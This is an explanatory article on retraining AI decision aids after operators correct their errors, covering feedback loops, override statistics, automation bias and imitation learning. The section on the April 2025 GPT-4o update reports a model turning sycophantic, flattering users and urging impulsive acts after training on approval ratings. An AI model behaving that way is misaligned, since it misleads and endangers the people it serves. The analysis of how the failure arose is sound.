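# Rapid retraining of AI decision aids after errors, and the risks of adaptation in safety-critical operations

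## How a decision aid is changed after it makes a mistake

An AI decision aid is a computer system that recommends an action to its operator, a person trained in the work who decides whether to follow the recommendation. It might propose a drug dose to a doctor, a new route to an air traffic controller, or an ambulance to a dispatcher. Many decision aids are used in safety-critical operations, where a wrong decision can kill or injure people or cause severe damage.

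Developers can use operators' corrections to change a decision aid within days of a mistake, sometimes within hours. Rapid retraining means changing the numbers inside the trained model that soon after an error. Whether this makes the work safer is not obvious and depends a good deal on what changes when somebody corrects the system.

### Advice and action

The FDA, the US regulator of medicines and medical devices, separates assistive AI from autonomous AI in its glossary. Assistive AI gives suggestions or information that help a person decide, such as software that shows a radiologist where an abnormality might be. An example of autonomous AI is software that picks out the normal X-rays and writes their reports without a radiologist. The glossary puts the two on a spectrum, which seems right, because an aid labelled assistive is nearer the autonomous end if its operator accepts everything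 unread. The European aviation regulator, EASA, has a similar category, "Level 1", for AI applications that enhance human capabilities.

In autumn 2025, for example, the US Air Force gave the same planning problems to AI tools from half a dozen companies and to military personnel from three countries. One problem was to reroute aircraft after damage to their home base. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), evaluators found 97 percent of the best tool's plans viable and tactically valid, against 48 percent of the humans' plans. The comparison favours the software, because the organisers had deliberately taken the humans outside their normal training and given them stand-in data. The colonel in charge said that none of the tools was ready for operational use. As is typical of decision aids, the software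 proposes courses of action, and a planner picks one, amends it or rejects it.

### What a trained model is

At the centre of most such aids is a model, a mathematical construct that turns input data into a prediction or a recommendation. A very small one could predict an ambulance's travel time like this:

minutes = a × kilometres + b × junctions + c × bridge crossings

The letters a, b and c are the model's parameters, also called weights. Engineers collect records of past trips, start from arbitrary values and let a training program adjust the values until the predictions come close to the recorded times. If the program has reached a = 1.5, b = 0.3 and c = 1, the model predicts 13 minutes for a trip of six kilometres with ten junctions and one bridge. If the real trip took 15, the program raises the parameters slightly and goes on to the next record. Large models have billions of parameters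 and far more complicated formulas, but they are trained in much the same way.

In ordinary software engineering, developers write down what each component must do. For a learned component, the training examples take the place of that specification, as the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains. This specification is always incomplete, because nobody can collect an example of every possible situation. Safety then depends on an assumption of smoothness, meaning that a new case between known cases should get an answer between the known answers. The same report adds that machine learning tends to favour common cases and to make more errors on rare ones.

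### An invented example

In this invented case, an ambulance service uses a dispatch aid that makes 200 recommendations a day. On average, 95 percent are right and ten a day are wrong. One recurring error is that the aid sends ambulances over a bridge that closes at night.

A trained model could easily end up doing this, because most trips in the records took place by day, when the bridge was the quickest way across. A call at midnight resembles a call at six in the evening in almost every recorded respect, but the right answer changes when the barrier comes down. The smoothness assumption, that similar cases have similar right answers, fails at that point.

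The dispatchers know about the bridge, so they reject the recommendation and send a crew by another route. An operator's rejection of a recommendation in favour of another action is called an override. The recommendation was a non-optimal response, meaning that a better one was available given what anyone could have known at the time. It was a mistake because the nightly closure follows a timetable. If a lorry had blocked the bridge thirty seconds earlier and nobody had reported it yet, the same recommendation would only have been unlucky.

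Overriding the aid protects the current patient, but it helps later patients only if somebody has built a way for the dispatcher's correction to be fed back into the system.

### The correction loop

That path has five steps: recommendation, feedback, update, check and release.

A correction is of little use without a record of the recommendation it corrected. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from an international forum of medical device regulators, suggests that manufacturers log the inputs, the output, the time, the user's actions and the model version. In the bridge example, such a log would let developers look up every midnight decision and see which version of the aid proposed the crossing.

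Feedback is anything operators do or say that developers use to change the aid, such as overrides, ratings, demonstrations of the right action, and written reports. Overrides are attractive because they require no extra effort from the operator, but an override by itself shows only that the operator disagreed with the aid, not who was right. IMDRF advises manufacturers to consider investigating when clinicians override a device frequently, even if technical monitoring shows the model performing as expected. Some feedback arrives late. A dispatcher learns about a closed bridge in minutes, while a doctor may wait weeks to find out whether a dose was right. This feedback delay limits how quickly developers can correct the aid based on known outcomes.

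An update is any change to the aid that can alter its recommendations. In the dispatch case, the developers might add the overridden calls to the training examples, each paired with the route the dispatcher chose, and rerun the training program. The result is a candidate, a new version on the developers' machines that no dispatcher has used yet. An older discussion paper, the FDA's *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, calls this first stage "learning" and reserves "update" for when the new version goes into use. Under either definition, the check belongs between producing the new version and putting it into use.

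The check tests whether the candidate now avoids the bridge at night and still correctly handles the calls that the old version got right. A case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong is a regression. Developers look for regressions by running the candidate on stored cases and comparing the answers.

Operators receive the candidate at release, either everywhere at once or in phases. IMDRF sees an advantage in releasing a medical device site by site, because problems can then surface before every hospital has it. Release should also be reversible. Returning to an earlier version after an update proves harmful is called a rollback, and it requires someone to have kept the earlier version and to know which version each site is running.

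*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes rapid retraining outside any safety-critical field. Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, improves a model called Composer while programmers are using it. It uses reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model with rewards and penalties instead of correct answers. The company collects billions of tokens (fragments of text and code) from users' sessions and converts users' reactions into rewards. It then adjusts all the model's weights, tests the new version for significant regressions and deploys it if the results are good. The whole cycle takes about five hours. Composer's users usually react within an hour of a suggested edit, and a bad edit rarely hurts anyone, so this speed shows what is technically possible but is little guide to what an ambulance service could responsibly do.

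### Locked, batch-retrained and online-learning systems

Decision aids differ in how often they go round this loop, and in whether a person stands anywhere in it.

A locked system, the traditional kind, keeps its parameters fixed in use until a new version replaces it. In *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (2023), Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues at a US Navy aviation centre describe the standard practice of training a model on one set of data, testing it on separate data, then saving it and making no further changes to its weights. Under the FDA glossary's definition, a locked model also gives the same output each time it receives the same input. However, some AI models, including ones that generate text, can answer an identical question differently even when their parameters are fixed. A locked dispatch aid would keep proposing the bridge every night until the next version,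 perhaps months away, but the dispatchers would at least know what to expect of it.

In a batch-retrained system, developers gather feedback for some hours or days and then retrain on the whole batch. Composer is retrained this way, although its makers use the phrase "real-time" in their title. Jackson and colleagues say that their training signal is noisy and needs large batches before any progress shows. Developers can adjust the current parameters, which is faster but puts earlier learning at some risk, or train from scratch on old and new examples together. A textbook chapter, *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, reports that many organisations combine the two, retraining fully every month or year and making small incremental updates in between when something is urgent. For the dispatch service, developers might train a candidate on a week's overrides on Sunday and,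 after a check, release it to the control room on Monday.

Online learning goes further by continuing to train the model during use, so that each new case or small group of cases changes it. The international standard ISO/IEC 22989 calls this continuous learning. The entry *continuous learning* in AKIT, an Estonian glossary, gives the standard's definition as incremental training that takes place "on an ongoing basis during the operation phase". With online learning, each override from the bridge would shift the parameters slightly, and one night the aid would propose a different route, with no announcement and without anyone having chosen when the change would happen. Any check on a change has to run automatically or after the change has taken effect.

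Designers can also combine continuous learning with controlled release. The system that Goodman and colleagues built, intended for tracking on the decks of aircraft carriers, holds two sets of weights. One set goes on changing with new data, and the other sits in reserve. The changing set replaces the reserved set only under three conditions:

- a human supervisor approves, unless someone has switched that requirement off;
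- the new weights meet the safety and performance standards;
- the old weights fail those standards, or they do worse than the new ones and the designers have set the system to maximise performance.

The team tested this on small images of rotated digits, which are far removed from flight deck operations. But the design shows that how often a model learns can be set separately from how often its operators face a different model.

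### Changes that are not retraining

Retraining is one of several possible repairs, and it is probably the wrong one for the bridge. The small formula above has no term for the time of day, so retraining it on the dispatchers' overrides can make the bridge less attractive at midnight only by raising c, which also makes it less attractive at noon. More feedback would not help, because a model cannot learn a distinction that its inputs do not contain.

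The developers can also write a rule that blocks the crossing during closing hours, whatever the model recommends. They can add the bridge's timetable to the aid's map, which changes the input data but not the model. If the aid includes a language model, they can add a sentence about the bridge to the instructions the model receives with every call. Some products also have settings that a site can adjust within a range the manufacturer has already validated. IMDRF calls this "customization", as distinct from "localization", which means retraining on a site's own data. The chapter *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning* lists blunter measures: go back to an earlier version, filter out the inputs or outputs that cause problems, or take the system offline.

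People often use "retraining" for all of these changes. Strictly, the word covers only changes to learned parameters, and a risk-management standard for medical devices from ISO, the international standards body, refers to retraining a model "to redefine its parameters". The looser usage can mislead anyone judging how well fast correction works. An earlier round of the Air Force trials, described in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, used software that had been in development for only two weeks.

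## What an operator's correction does and does not show

Before making any repair, developers have to establish that the recommendation was wrong. An operator's correction is often the only evidence available quickly, but it is weaker than it looks.

### Bad advice and bad luck

A non-optimal response, like the advice to cross the bridge at midnight, is worse than another that was available, judged by what could be known at the time rather than in hindsight. If an ambulance service has no helicopter, sending the nearest ambulance is not a mistake merely because a helicopter would have been quicker. Somebody also has to choose the standard for comparing responses, such as the shortest average journey.

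Suppose the bridge route takes 10 minutes by day, except that an unforeseeable blockage makes one trip in twenty take 30. The average is 11 minutes, while a tunnel route always takes 14. If the service wants the shortest average journey, the aid should propose the bridge by day. At night the bridge is closed by a barrier, which occasionally jams open. A crew that drives there and finds the barrier down has to turn back and needs 25 minutes.

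| Advice to take the bridge | What the crew found | Journey | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| By day | Clear road | 10 minutes | Good advice, good result |
| By day | Unforeseeable blockage | 30 minutes | Good advice, bad luck |
| At night | Barrier down | 25 minutes | Bad advice, bad result |
| At night | Barrier jammed open | 10 minutes | Bad advice, saved by luck |

A program that learned only from journey times would penalise the unlucky daytime trip and reward the lucky night one. Luck averages out over thousands of trips, but a rapidly retrained aid may not have that many to learn from. If it learns from four daytime crossings at a time, nearly one batch in five will contain a blockage. The blockage raises that batch's average to at least 15 minutes and makes the tunnel look better.

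*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a study of how to assess decisions, holds that outcomes directly measure decision quality only under strong assumptions, such as that the decision maker had enough information to learn the real probabilities. Decisions could instead be checked against an answer key that gives the right choice for every case, but such a key is often impractical to assemble, and the researchers could not produce a credible one under realistic conditions.

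### When experts disagree or know more

Two dispatchers who know everything in that table can still disagree. One may want the bridge because it is faster on average, while the other wants the tunnel for a patient who is bleeding heavily and would probably survive a 14-minute trip but not a 30-minute one. They are applying different standards, and until the service picks one, nobody can say which recommendation is non-optimal.

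In medicine, experts disagree even about recorded cases they can study without time pressure. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, had a physician, a pharmacist and a nurse separately review 382 medication alerts from an emergency department in Seoul. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. Kappa was 0.47 on whether an alert suited the patient and 0.28 on whether the doctor had responded properly. Kappa can be this low even when reviewers agree on most cases. The panel finally approved 92 percent of the doctors' responses, and two people approving at random at that rate would agree about 85 percent of the time. The reviewers disagreed on the few doubtful cases, which are the ones developers would most like to learn from.

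Agreement was much higher in *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, where reviewers of 300 overridden alerts reached a kappa of 0.93. This may be partly because the alerts all concerned drugs that can harm the kidneys, and because a researcher had extracted the relevant facts before the second reviewer saw each case. When reviewers with the same facts still disagree, it is probably better to record the case as disputed than to force a label on it.

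Operators may also know something the aid could not. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) gives the example of two patients with identical chest X-rays, one of whom has a partly collapsed lung. A physician who can tell them apart must be using information the X-rays do not contain. Under the definition above, what the operator knew counts as knowable, so a recommendation can be non-optimal even though the model made the best possible use of its inputs. As with the closed bridge, retraining alone will not fix such an error.

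Proving that operators have such knowledge is hard. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) studied college advisers at Georgia State University who worked with an algorithm that flagged students at risk. For five of 20 types of intervention, the advisers' interventions were still related to students' results after accounting for everything the algorithm could see. The paper estimates that two in three interventions plausibly came from an expert using extra context, and the advisers' notes do mention money troubles and personal circumstances. But it also proves that records of past decisions alone can never establish that operators have such knowledge, because passing its statistical test is necessary but not sufficient.

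Operators' extra knowledge does not make them right overall, either. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at two Swedish ambulance dispatch centres. When several lower-priority patients were waiting for one free ambulance, a risk model marked one of them, and the dispatcher could follow that suggestion or not. The researchers counted a decision as right if the ambulance went to the patient whose vital signs, measured later, were worst.

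Dispatchers who saw the model's choice were right in 68.3 percent of cases, against 62.5 percent for those who did not, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. Random choice would have been right in 55.7 percent. Dispatchers followed the model 80.9 percent of the time, and the researchers estimate that always following it would have raised their accuracy to 72.2 percent. If so, when dispatchers chose differently from the model, its choice would have been right about 20 percentage points more often than theirs.

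That estimate comes from an analysis the team added afterwards. Dispatchers had also removed from the trial any case that location should decide, or where a patient was lying outdoors in the cold. Those are the cases where a dispatcher's judgment is most likely to be better than the model's output.

### What each kind of feedback reveals

| Feedback | What it reveals | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
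| Override | The operator preferred another action, and usually which one | Why, and whether the operator was right |
| Rating | The user approved or disapproved | What would have been better, and whether the approval was deserved |
| Demonstration | A complete alternative action | Whether that action was the best one |
| Later outcome | What followed the action taken | What the rejected action would have led to, and how much was luck |

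Overrides have attracted the most ambitious proposals. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, treat each one as a statement of preference by an expert and sort them by cause:

- The clinician knows something about the patient that the system does not, for example that the patient has stopped taking a drug. Developers should add that information to the inputs.
- The clinician has the same information and disagrees. This is direct evidence about the recommendation.
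- The clinician agrees but has no time today. Developers should discard the case.
- A clinic rule takes precedence. Developers should give the system the rule.
- The clinician lacks the skill or confidence to carry out the recommendation. It may be perfectly good, and the clinician needs support.

All five can look the same in a log, so somebody has to infer the cause. A wrong inference can lead to what Singh and colleagues call suppression bias. Their example is a heart-failure drug that guidelines recommend. If 35 of 50 doctors reject it because they have never started a patient on it, a system that counts votes will treat the drug as a poor choice and stop recommending it.

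Their remedy is to give more weight to clinicians with more skill in the field concerned:

weight = β₀ + β₁ × skill

Skill runs from 0 to 1, and β₀ and β₁ are positive numbers. With invented values of β₀ = 0.1 and β₁ = 1, an override by a doctor with skill 0.2 has a weight of 0.3, and an acceptance by a doctor with skill 0.9 has a weight of 1. In a simple weighted vote, the 35 overrides count for 10.5 and the 15 acceptances for 15, so the drug stays.

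The skill scores seem to be the weak point. The system would estimate a clinician's skill from how well its current model of good care predicts that clinician's decisions, and it would build the model mainly from the clinicians it scores highly. A group of senior doctors with the same bad habit could score well and pass the habit on to the model. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this and want to check the finished model against patient outcomes. Their scheme grew out of work at a company, Altitude, and the paper reports no test of it.

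It can be hard to tell what doctors intended, even from a complete log. In Seoul, an earlier analysis based only on logs put the override rate at 61.9 percent. Park and colleagues read the patients' records and found that many doctors had cancelled an order after an alert, then placed the same order again within 48 hours. Counting these as overrides helped raise the rate to 92.9 percent, although the sample also favoured alerts that doctors often ignored. When the team classified doctors' responses from the logs alone, 7 percent of overridden alerts had been appropriate, compared with 7.7 percent of apparently accepted ones. A developer who trained on those logs would have learned almost nothing about which alerts were appropriate.

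Demonstrations contain more detail, but people perform below their best when they correct a machine in the middle of a task. *Q-OIL* (2026), which concerns systems that learn when a human takes over, found that takeover actions were worse than the actions people chose when demonstrating the same task from the start. At the same points, the fully trained system also preferred different actions from the human's, and these had higher estimated value. One reason is that the supervisor cannot see the system's whole plan and may switch to another strategy halfway through. In the study, the system therefore uses takeovers as hints about what to try instead of being trained to copy them. If a dispatcher hastily reroutes a crew from a bridge to the motorway, the correction shows that the bridge was a bad idea but not that the motorway was the best alternative.

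Ratings are quick to give, and most contain little detail. Radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* wanted to mark the location of an error on the image and add a short comment, especially for recurring errors, such as when the software labels a monitoring wire as disease. That would be far more useful to a developer than a thumbs-down, provided it took only a few seconds.

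### Results that nobody sees

When the dispatcher rejects the bridge and sends the crew through the tunnel, the log gains a journey time for the tunnel but not for the bridge. The decision determines which results anyone can observe, a problem known as selective feedback, or "selective labels" among statisticians. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) gives the standard examples. A bank must make a loan to learn whether the borrower repays, and an employer must hire people to learn how well they work.

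Training only on cases with known results can go wrong, as *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) shows with a constructed example. In it, a model accepts only one type of case, and all the accepted cases turn out well. Retraining on those cases pushes the model's parameter to the highest value allowed, because no contrary case enters the data. The missing results are harder to fill in when the person deciding saw things that the records leave out. Both *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) and *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) include this complication in their mathematics.

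This problem has partial solutions. In the Swedish trial, researchers could score the rejected choice because nearly all the patients eventually had their vital signs measured, regardless of who got the first ambulance. In child protection, where hotline staff learn the outcomes only of reports they decide to investigate, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) combines those outcomes with the experts' decisions, drawing on cases where experts are consistent. In simulations, this method did better than the alternatives except in one set of conditions where it is known to fail. However, experts can be consistent because they all make the same mistake.

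With selective feedback, a system may also never correct a wrong lesson. Singh and colleagues describe a clinic whose doctors habitually refer too few patients to heart specialists. Their overrides teach the system to recommend fewer referrals. The doctors then have fewer recommendations to override, so the override rate falls and the system appears to be working well. Meanwhile, the few patients who needed a specialist get worse, and nobody connects their decline to the missing advice. Singh and colleagues propose to keep testing some of the recommendations the system has stopped making.

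The cases in which operators correct an aid are also unrepresentative. *Between Compliance and Complexity* (2026) found that ambulance dispatchers used an automatic assignment system less as events became more complex. An aid trained mainly on dispatchers' own choices would therefore learn from a disproportionate share of complex emergencies.

### Automation bias

Operators leave some errors uncorrected because they trust the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily and discount evidence against it. Operators may follow wrong advice, or they may overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it.

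Wrong suggestions from an AI can greatly reduce its users' accuracy. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among the very experienced ones.

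Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, report a much smaller figure. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with AI advice. In about 7 percent of the assisted assessments, the experts abandoned a correct judgement for wrong advice. This figure is not directly comparable with the mammogram figures, which cover only cases where the advice was wrong. Time pressure did not make the pathologists follow wrong advice more often, but it made the resulting errors larger.

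AI training does not remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed written cases with optional advice from a chatbot. Those who received planted errors in half the cases scored 73.3 percent, while the others scored 84.9 percent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra work. Requiring dispatchers to write a reason for every override would probably improve the reasons recorded but also reduce the number of overrides.

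People also fail to use correct advice from a model. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, a trial covering 5,242 emergency calls, a model recognised more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did, but its alerts did not significantly improve the dispatchers' recognition.

Automation bias does further harm when a system learns from its operators. If the training program counts acceptance as approval, every wrong recommendation that an operator accepts without scrutiny is treated as evidence that it was right. Singh and colleagues give the example of a clinician who accepts 95 percent of all recommendations without really assessing them. Her acceptances contain almost no information, but a simple learning system treats them as an expert's approval. Something similar happens when the human and the machine make the same mistake independently.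 *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes a study in which AI advice that matched a pathologist's own wrong estimate entrenched the error, an effect called "false confirmation". The log then appears to contain two independent judgments supporting the wrong answer.

### What 175 overrides are worth

Over ten days, the hypothetical dispatch aid makes 2,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. Suppose the dispatchers override 80 of the wrong ones and 95 of the 1,900 right ones, which is very good by most standards.

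| Recommendation | Overridden | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Right | 95 | 1,805 | 1,900 |
| Total | 175 | 1,825 | 2,000 |

Only 80 of the 175 overrides, or 46 percent, mark a real error. Dispatchers reject just 5 percent of good advice, but good advice is nineteen times as common as bad, so these mistaken rejections account for the other 95 overrides. If the developers trained the aid to agree with every override, more than half of the training examples would be wrong.

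Real operators may do worse. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) gave 38 doctors invented AI recommendations for two drugs in a simulated ward with a patient mannequin. The doctors said they would stop 83 percent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 percent of the safe ones. At those rates, the dispatch aid's 2,000 recommendations would produce 83 correct overrides and 551 mistaken ones, so only 13 percent of overrides would indicate a real error. This is a rough estimate at best, because stopping a safe dose is not always a mistake and the researchers had told the doctors that nobody had yet tested the tool on current patients.

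For the drug alerts in Seoul, by contrast, reviewers judged 340 of 355 overrides (96 percent) justified, because nearly all the alerts were inappropriate. An override's value as evidence of an error depends heavily on how often the aid is wrong, so overrides can become less informative as an aid improves. If the dispatch aid's errors fell from 100 to 20 and the dispatchers behaved as before, they would make 16 correct overrides and 99 mistaken ones, and only 14 percent would mark a real error. Singh and colleagues expect the remaining overrides to become more informative as a system improves, but that can happen only if operators also reject less of the good advice.

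A second reviewer helps a lot. Suppose an experienced dispatcher reviews all 175 overrides the next day, upholding 72 of the 80 correct ones and 19 of the 95 mistaken ones. Of the 91 upheld overrides, 72 are correct, or 79 percent, though the review has rejected eight correct ones. The gain depends on the reviewer's independence. If the reviewer tends to side with colleagues and upholds 57 of the mistaken overrides, the figure is only 56 percent. Hiding the original decision from the reviewer would probably help, though it might also hide what the original dispatcher knew.

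Reviewing overrides will not find the 20 errors that the dispatchers accepted, so somebody has to check accepted recommendations too. This is tedious, because only about one in 90 is wrong. Reviewing 175 randomly chosen acceptances would find about two errors, compared with 80 from reviewing the 175 overrides. Checking acceptances is still worthwhile, because a falling override rate is ambiguous. If tired dispatchers caught 40 errors instead of 80, overrides would drop from 175 to 135 and the aid would seem to have improved, while the number of errors recorded in the data as successes would triple to 60.

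### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that training on users' approval had helped to make worse. OpenAI trains such models partly by reinforcement learning, using several separately weighted reward signals. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also made changes involving memory and fresher data.

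The updated model was sycophantic: it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The new signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, probably made matters worse, because user feedback can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and the ratings may not have been the whole cause. The model need not have been gaming its reward in any elaborate way, since people often do like agreement.

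Before release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's stored test questions, and a small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy as the problem, and none of OpenAI's release tests measured it. OpenAI released the update despite these testers' unease, and later described this as "the wrong call".

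OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It has since promised to test for sycophancy before release and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics are good.

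Much of this would apply to a dispatch centre. A training signal based on approval measures only approval, whoever gives it, and adding it weakens the influence of the other signals. An aid trained to avoid overrides may learn to propose whatever dispatchers are used to doing. If no test measures the quality that has deteriorated, good results on other tests don't rule out the decline, and an experienced dispatcher's vague complaint may be the only warning.

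Trained operators differ from chatbot users in ways that should help. They follow protocols, they are accountable for the result, and many of their decisions can be checked against facts, such as whether a bridge was open. They also seem less inclined to follow bad advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that members of the American public followed incorrect AI advice in 9.0 percent of trials, compared with 3.9 percent for cadets at West Point, the US military academy. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of automation bias, or none, in studies where experts did their own kind of work. Trainees are a partial exception. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, incorrect AI feedback on X-ray images lowered students' accuracy by 9.6 percentage points, twice the drop for participants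 as a whole. The mammogram results suggest that experts can also be misled once they trust a system.

The dispatch centre has far less usage data than OpenAI had for detecting a bad update. Even with 500 million weekly ChatGPT users, OpenAI needed two days of monitoring to recognise the problem. In two days the dispatch aid makes 400 recommendations and, at the rates assumed above, dispatchers override about 35 of them. An update that doubled the aid's errors would raise overrides to about 50, which a careful supervisor might notice, but an update that made its errors more agreeable to dispatchers would reduce overrides.

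## How systems are corrected within hours or days, and whether the errors stay fixed

Developers who know that a recommendation was wrong can often change the aid the same day. Checking whether the change worked usually takes longer, because they have to look at more than the original error.

### What counts as recovery

A system has recovered from an error when three things are true:

- The error has stopped. The dispatch aid no longer proposes the closed bridge at midnight.
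- Similar errors have stopped. The aid also avoids the ferry that does not run at night.
- Nothing else has become worse. The aid still proposes the bridge at noon, and its advice about the rest of the city is as good as before.

A rule blocking the bridge during closing hours would not fix the ferry problem, and retraining on the midnight overrides could make the daytime advice worse.

How long the faulty version stays in use also matters. Suppose two of the dispatch aid's ten daily errors involve the bridge. A repair after one day instead of seven prevents 12 bad recommendations. But if the hurried repair introduces one new error a day and nobody notices for a month, it causes 30 bad recommendations.

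Repairs of rare errors are hard to confirm. If the bridge error used to occur twice a night, three nights without it are good evidence of a repair. Three months without an error that used to occur once a month on average are weaker evidence, because a gap that long would occur by chance about one time in twenty even without a repair.

### Rollback or repair

A rollback is usually the fastest remedy because the earlier version already exists, people have used it, and nobody needs to understand the fault before switching back. OpenAI rolled back its sycophantic GPT-4o update in about a day.

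However, a rollback helps only if an update introduced the error, and it also discards the update's improvements. The dispatch aid has proposed the closed bridge since its first day, so there is no earlier version without the error. A repair can remove an old error and keep later improvements, but the developers have to find the cause, and the result is a new version that no operator has used.

A service can also limit what the system does while its developers look for the cause. The dispatch centre could switch off the aid's routing at night and leave the rest running. This is less convenient, but it stops the harm without anyone having to rush a repair. If a recent update caused the error, it seems sensible to roll it back first and repair it afterwards.

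### One step of training

Retraining consists of many small changes to the parameters, and most training programs calculate each change with the same formula:

new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient of the loss

The loss measures how wrong the model's answer was. The gradient lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased. Subtracting the gradient therefore moves every parameter in the direction that reduces the loss, and the step size determines how far.

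For example, the small travel-time model from the start predicted 13 minutes for a trip of six kilometres with ten junctions and one bridge, using a = 1.5 per kilometre, b = 0.3 per junction and c = 1 per bridge. The trip took 15 minutes. If the loss is half the square of the error, the gradient for each parameter is the error, −2, times the matching input, which is −12 for a, −20 for b and −2 for c. With a step size of 0.001, the parameters become 1.512, 0.32 and 1.002.

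| Step size | New prediction for the same trip | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 13.27 minutes | Closes about a seventh of the gap |
| 0.0073 | 15.00 minutes | Closes the gap exactly |
| 0.01 | 15.74 minutes | Overshoots |
| 0.02 | 18.48 minutes | Ends further off than before, and repeating the step makes it worse still |

A value of 0.0073 fixes the trip in one step, which might appeal to a developer in a hurry. But that step attributes the delay mainly to the junctions, because the trip had ten of them, and hardly at all to the bridge, even if the bridge was the cause. As a result, the prediction for another trip, three kilometres with 20 junctions and no bridge, rises from 10.5 minutes to 13.7. If 10.5 minutes was right, correcting the first trip has added an error of 3.2 minutes to the second.

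Retraining in small steps over many records largely avoids this, because the peculiarities of single trips tend to cancel out. They are unlikely to cancel out in a handful of overrides from one night.

### Mixing old examples with new ones

The usual protection is to train on old examples along with the new ones. If the program alternates between the two trips above in small steps, it settles near a = 1.92, b = 0.24 and c = 1.10, and predicts both correctly.

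Even so, the estimate for a 20-kilometre drive with five junctions, which is unlike either trip, rises from 31.5 minutes to 39.6, because old examples protect the model's estimates only for the kinds of case they represent. Researchers call the loss of what a model learned earlier "forgetting", and it is a large subject.

Cursor's engineers train their coding model almost entirely on data from the version currently in use. According to Jackson and colleagues, data from other versions would make training harder and raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

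### Labelling the situations the learner reaches

Old examples from experts at work have a further gap, since they show only the situations that experts get into. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explained the problem in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. When each action affects the next situation, a small mistake takes a learner that copies an expert into a situation the expert never faced. The learner has no example to follow there, so it is likely to make another mistake.

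A dispatch aid trained on the records of experienced dispatchers could send three ambulances north in ten minutes and leave the south with none. If those dispatchers never let that happen, their records contain no example of what to do next.

Let ε be the learner's error rate in the kinds of situations the expert met, and T the number of steps in the task. In the worst case, the expected number of mistakes grows with T²ε, which is 10 for an error rate of one in 1,000 and a task of 100 steps. If the learner had the same error rate in the situations it reaches by itself, the expected number would be Tε, or 0.1.

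To get closer to the lower figure, Ross and his co-authors proposed DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. The expert does the task, and the program trains a first version on the record.
2. That version does the task, and the program records every situation it reaches.
3. The expert gives the right action for each of those situations.
4. The program adds these examples to all the earlier ones and trains a new version on the whole collection.
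5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 with each new version, and the developers keep the one that does best in validation.

One test of the training method DAgger used a kart-racing video game with a track the kart could fall off. A learner that only copied the expert's driving did not improve with more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and showed little about recovering from a mistake. With DAgger and one lap of training per round, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never after 15. In Super Mario Bros., the copying learner often got stuck against obstacles because the expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching them and so had never shown how to get free.

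Ross and colleagues also proved that DAgger's mistakes need not multiply in this way if the number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to the length of the task. The guarantee is only as good as the best model the program could have chosen, so DAgger would not help a model that lacks an input it needs, such as the time of day.

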